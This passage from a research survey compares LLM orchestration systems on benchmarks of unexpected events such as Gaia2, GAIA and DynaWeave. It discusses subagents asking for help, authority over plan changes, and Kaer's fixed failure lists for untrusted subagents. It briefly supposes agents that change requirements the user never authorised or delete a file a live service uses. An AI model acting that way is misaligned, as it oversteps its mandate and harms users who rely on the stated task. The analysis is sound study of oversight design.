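| System | When an assignment can change | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, a single agent | at any step | 21.9 | 28.1 | 37.5 |
| AutoAgents | never | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Skill-MAS | never | 0 | 9.4 | 0 |
| MAS² | after preset triggers, such as errors | 12.5 | 21.9 | 3.1 |
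| Orchestra-o1 | between rounds of delegation | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| AOrchestra | after a subagent returns | 25.0 | 18.8 | 24.1 |
| POrchestra | when a subagent asks | 43.8 | 31.3 | 46.9 |

Fixed teams almost always failed. The single agent did better than AOrchestra with two of the three models, probably because it had the whole task in its context and saw every new message itself. Dividing the work created a gap between what the orchestrator knew and what the subagent knew, and POrchestra's messages closed part of it.

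The subagents were copies of the orchestrator's model only in the Gemini column, which is also where POrchestra gained least on these scenarios. It solved ten of the 32 (31.3 per cent), and the single agent solved nine. Across all the tasks, POrchestra with Gemini subagents beat its best rival by three GAIA tasks, nine Gaia2 scenarios and one software problem. The evidence that asking helps copies of the orchestrator's model is therefore weaker than the overall average suggests.

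Comparisons like these also depend on how researchers set up the rival systems. For example, ReAct with Gemini 3 Flash solved 49 per cent of the GAIA tasks in Ruan and colleagues' tests and 69 per cent in Feng and colleagues' tests.

### Which parts of the message matter

Feng and colleagues also removed parts of POrchestra to see which ones it needed. When the orchestrator could no longer revise a subagent's goal, success on Gaia2 fell by 10.2 percentage points. Preventing changes to the context lowered it by 7.8 points, to the tools by 7.1 and to the step budget by 6.3. More context, tools or steps were not enough when the goal was out of date.

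Evidence was the most important of the message's three parts, because without it the orchestrator had only the subagent's word that a change was needed. The instructions for GAIA tasks require the subagent to copy the relevant tool output exactly and to keep its own conclusions elsewhere in the message. This supports the earlier criterion that a claim of surprise should rest on something others can check, although the orchestrator reads the evidence together with the subagent's argument.

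In another experiment, subagents lost tools at random while they worked. Those that could ask for help recovered in 92 per cent of cases, with a mean delay of 1.67 steps. Feng and colleagues also had the orchestrator review the work every 5, 10 or 20 steps. More frequent reviews shortened the delay and improved recovery, but cost more. On Gaia2, more frequent reviews helped with the Adaptability scenarios but could interrupt other work and lower the overall success rate. The cautious agents in Tileworld had a similar problem, because reviewing a plan takes effort whether or not anything has changed.

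Messages can save more money than they cost. With DeepSeek-V3.2 subagents on Gaia2, messages made up about 9 per cent of POrchestra's costs, yet it cost 40 per cent less per task than AOrchestra. On GAIA, messages made up about a third of its costs, and it cost only 11 per cent less.

POrchestra runs only one subagent at a time, so its results do not show what happens when many copies make the same discovery at once, or when one copy rebuilds a plan that others are still following. Feng and colleagues leave coordination among simultaneous subagents to future work.

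### How unexpected the events are

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a smartphone with twelve apps, in which messages arrive and time passes while the model is thinking. In one Adaptability task, the user is meeting a friend to view a property and tells the agent to update the calendar if the friend suggests another property or time. The friend's reply changes what the agent has to do, but the instruction already covers that case, so the agent only has to learn which case applies.

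These tasks are still hard. With extended reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet solved 42.1 per cent of the Adaptability scenarios and GPT-5 solved 40.4 per cent, although GPT-5 solved 79.6 per cent of the search tasks. Both models date from 2025, so the scores better indicate which tasks are difficult than what the best agents can do now. An agent that often mishandles a change described in its instructions is unlikely to do better with one that nobody mentioned.

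Three other results from Gaia2 separate difficulties that occur together in practice:

- *Distraction.* Froger and colleagues added random tool failures and irrelevant events, such as spam, to a smaller set of scenarios. GPT-5 solved 35 per cent of them, compared with an average of 48 per cent across the five ordinary groups.
- *Time to think.* GPT-5 solved none of the scenarios with tight deadlines when its thinking took up simulated time, and 34 per cent when it did not. An agent that responds to a surprise by reasoning at length may find the right answer too late.
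- *Delegation to copies.* In another version, the main agent could no longer use the apps and had to send requests to subagents running on the same model. GPT-5's score was then only 18 per cent.

The last figure suggests that a copy may lose much of the information it needs when that information has to pass through messages, although the figure does not measure surprises.

One of POrchestra's recorded runs shows how an event the user foresaw can still surprise a subagent when the orchestrator delegates only part of the task. A user wanted to invite a client, Deniz, to a wine bar. If Deniz confirmed within three minutes of an email, the agent was to book a cab and message a group of colleagues. The orchestrator told its subagent to arrange the invitation but left out the conditional part. When emails began to arrive, the subagent asked what to do about them, and the orchestrator extended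 the subagent's assignment. The first two emails came from other people, and the third was Deniz's confirmation. AOrchestra failed the same task because two successive subagents concluded that no confirmation had come.

The user had foreseen the reply and described it exactly, so the contingency was missing only from the subagent's instruction. The run is good evidence that asking can repair an incomplete handover, but weaker evidence about situations that neither the user nor the orchestrator had considered.

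The experiment with missing tools has a similar limit. POrchestra's subagents have standing instructions to ask for help when their tools are insufficient. A missing tool is also easy to notice because it stops the subagent from doing what it intended. By contrast, a subagent can still delete a file that a live service is reading.

*DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that case. Its program uses a language model to invent events that could interfere with an existing task, such as another customer taking a hotel room or a typhoon warning at a traveller's destination. Some events come with a notification, and others reveal only part of what has changed. Silent events come with no notification, so the agent can discover them only by using its tools. To find out that somebody else has just taken a hotel room, for example, it may have to recheck a fact it established a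 few steps earlier.

Under the strictest checks, Yang and colleagues keep an event only if the solution to the original task now fails and an adapted solution succeeds. Like the earlier test for a real surprise, this excludes events that are merely new.

The researchers then collected 2,095 successful runs from a stronger model and trained smaller models to imitate them. On CostBench, where tools fail or change in price during a task, the smallest model's completion rate rose from 3 to 70 per cent. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, a model with 9 billion parameters scored 32.28, compared with 32.19 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Neither benchmark was part of the training, so the models had learned something more general than how to deal with particular events. But the training did include many examples of tools and resources becoming unavailable, so the models may have learned to check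 their assumptions more often, or may simply have become familiar with a common kind of disruption.

A designer or a program must be able to describe every event in these benchmarks in advance, because otherwise nobody could score the response. The orchestrator may still not have considered an event while planning, but the reported scores do not show whether it did. Researchers could search the plan and reasoning it wrote before the event for any mention of it. This would exclude clear cases of foresight, though an unmentioned possibility might still have influenced the plan. No such test covers an event that the orchestrator could not have imagined if asked.

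### Changing the plan without changing the task

An agent that adapts its plan may change something it had no authority to change. Yang and colleagues give the example of a meeting planned for 15:30. If the user moves it to 16:00, an agent that still books 15:30 is following an outdated instruction. If instead the room becomes unavailable, the agent should look for another room. Moving the meeting to 16:00 would be the opposite error, because the user has not authorized a new time. Yang and colleagues' scoring program drops a requirement only when the user explicitly cancels it.

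This rule suits tasks where the user has stated every requirement that matters. It helps less in the file example, where the instruction requires the subagent to delete the original but the live service gives it a good reason not to. Deletion could be part of the task or only a way to free disk space, depending on the purpose, which the orchestrator may not have stated.

POrchestra deals with this by letting subagents propose changes but leaving the decision to the orchestrator, which has the original request. The orchestrator keeps what economists call the residual control right. The instructions for Gaia2 treat the user's original request as a lasting contract that later messages supplement. Subagents must report any new message before they take another action with outside effects. In the wine bar example, two of the subagent's three requests concerned irrelevant emails, but resolving these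 false alarms took only a short exchange.

The instructions for software tasks set a higher threshold. Subagents must handle ordinary errors and failed tests themselves, and ask only when they need a change to the task or its resources. Failed tests are routine in programming, so reporting each one would produce many false alarms. Feng and colleagues add that requests for revision should stay within explicit limits on what the agents may do, and that humans should oversee consequential actions.

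The orchestrator also has to decide how much of a subagent's report to trust. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) considers systems in which some subagents may be malicious. In its design, a subagent reports a problem by picking a failure type from a fixed list, and the orchestrator never reads the subagent's own description. Each failure type permits certain repairs to the plan, and any revised plan must also satisfy rules set before the work began.

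Mallick and colleagues argue against trying to anticipate every failure in the original rules, because rules broad enough to cover every agent that might fail or be needed would hardly constrain anything. With two versions of GPT-5.6, their system completed 64 and 66 per cent of tasks designed to require replanning, while a system that kept replanning within rules generated at the start completed 54 and 34 per cent.

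Because the list of failures is fixed, a subagent that finds a live service can report it only if one of the listed failures is close enough, and it cannot explain what is unusual about the case. In the basic version of the system, replanning begins only when a subtask fails, and deleting a file that a service reads does not count as a failure if the deletion succeeds. An optional check of each subagent's output can start replanning even when the subagent claims success, but only if the checking model recognizes what is wrong.

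The failure types come from a study by Mert Cemri and colleagues, who analysed records of multi-agent systems at work. According to a summary by Mallick and colleagues, they sort failures into flaws in the system's design, breakdowns in communication when context is lost between agents, and missing or faulty checks of intermediate results. There is no separate category for surprises in the outside world. An outage caused by deleting a file that a service was using would probably be classed as lost context or a missing check, depending on whether the orchestrator had known about the service.

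### Learning from what subagents ask

An orchestrator can also learn from requests for help what its instructions tend to leave out. Feng and colleagues trained a small orchestrator on these requests. For each request, a language model judges whether the orchestrator could have prevented the problem using only the information it had when it delegated the work. If so, the model writes a short correction, and training moves the orchestrator towards the decision it would have made if it had seen the correction.

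In one example, an orchestrator had to find the postal code with the lowest rate of property crime. It already had the figures for 18 postal codes, the lowest of which was 3.44, but did not pass them to the subagent that looked up the remaining 12. The lowest figure the subagent found was 12.17, and it asked for the missing figures rather than treat this as the overall minimum. The fix was to include known results in the instruction from the start.

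Under its instructions, the judging model must not assume that the orchestrator already knew facts that emerged later, or treat a request by itself as proof of a mistake. For example, if the user changes the task halfway through, the original instruction was not at fault. These rules separate preventable omissions from events the orchestrator could not reasonably have anticipated, although a model judging after the fact may find an omission more obvious than it was.

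Adding these corrections to training on final results raised success on the Adaptability scenarios from 29.7 to 37.5 per cent. It does not guarantee that the orchestrator will answer correctly. In another recorded run, a subagent asked for help finding a website, and the orchestrator guessed an address. The address led the subagent to an essay-writing service, and the task ran out of time.
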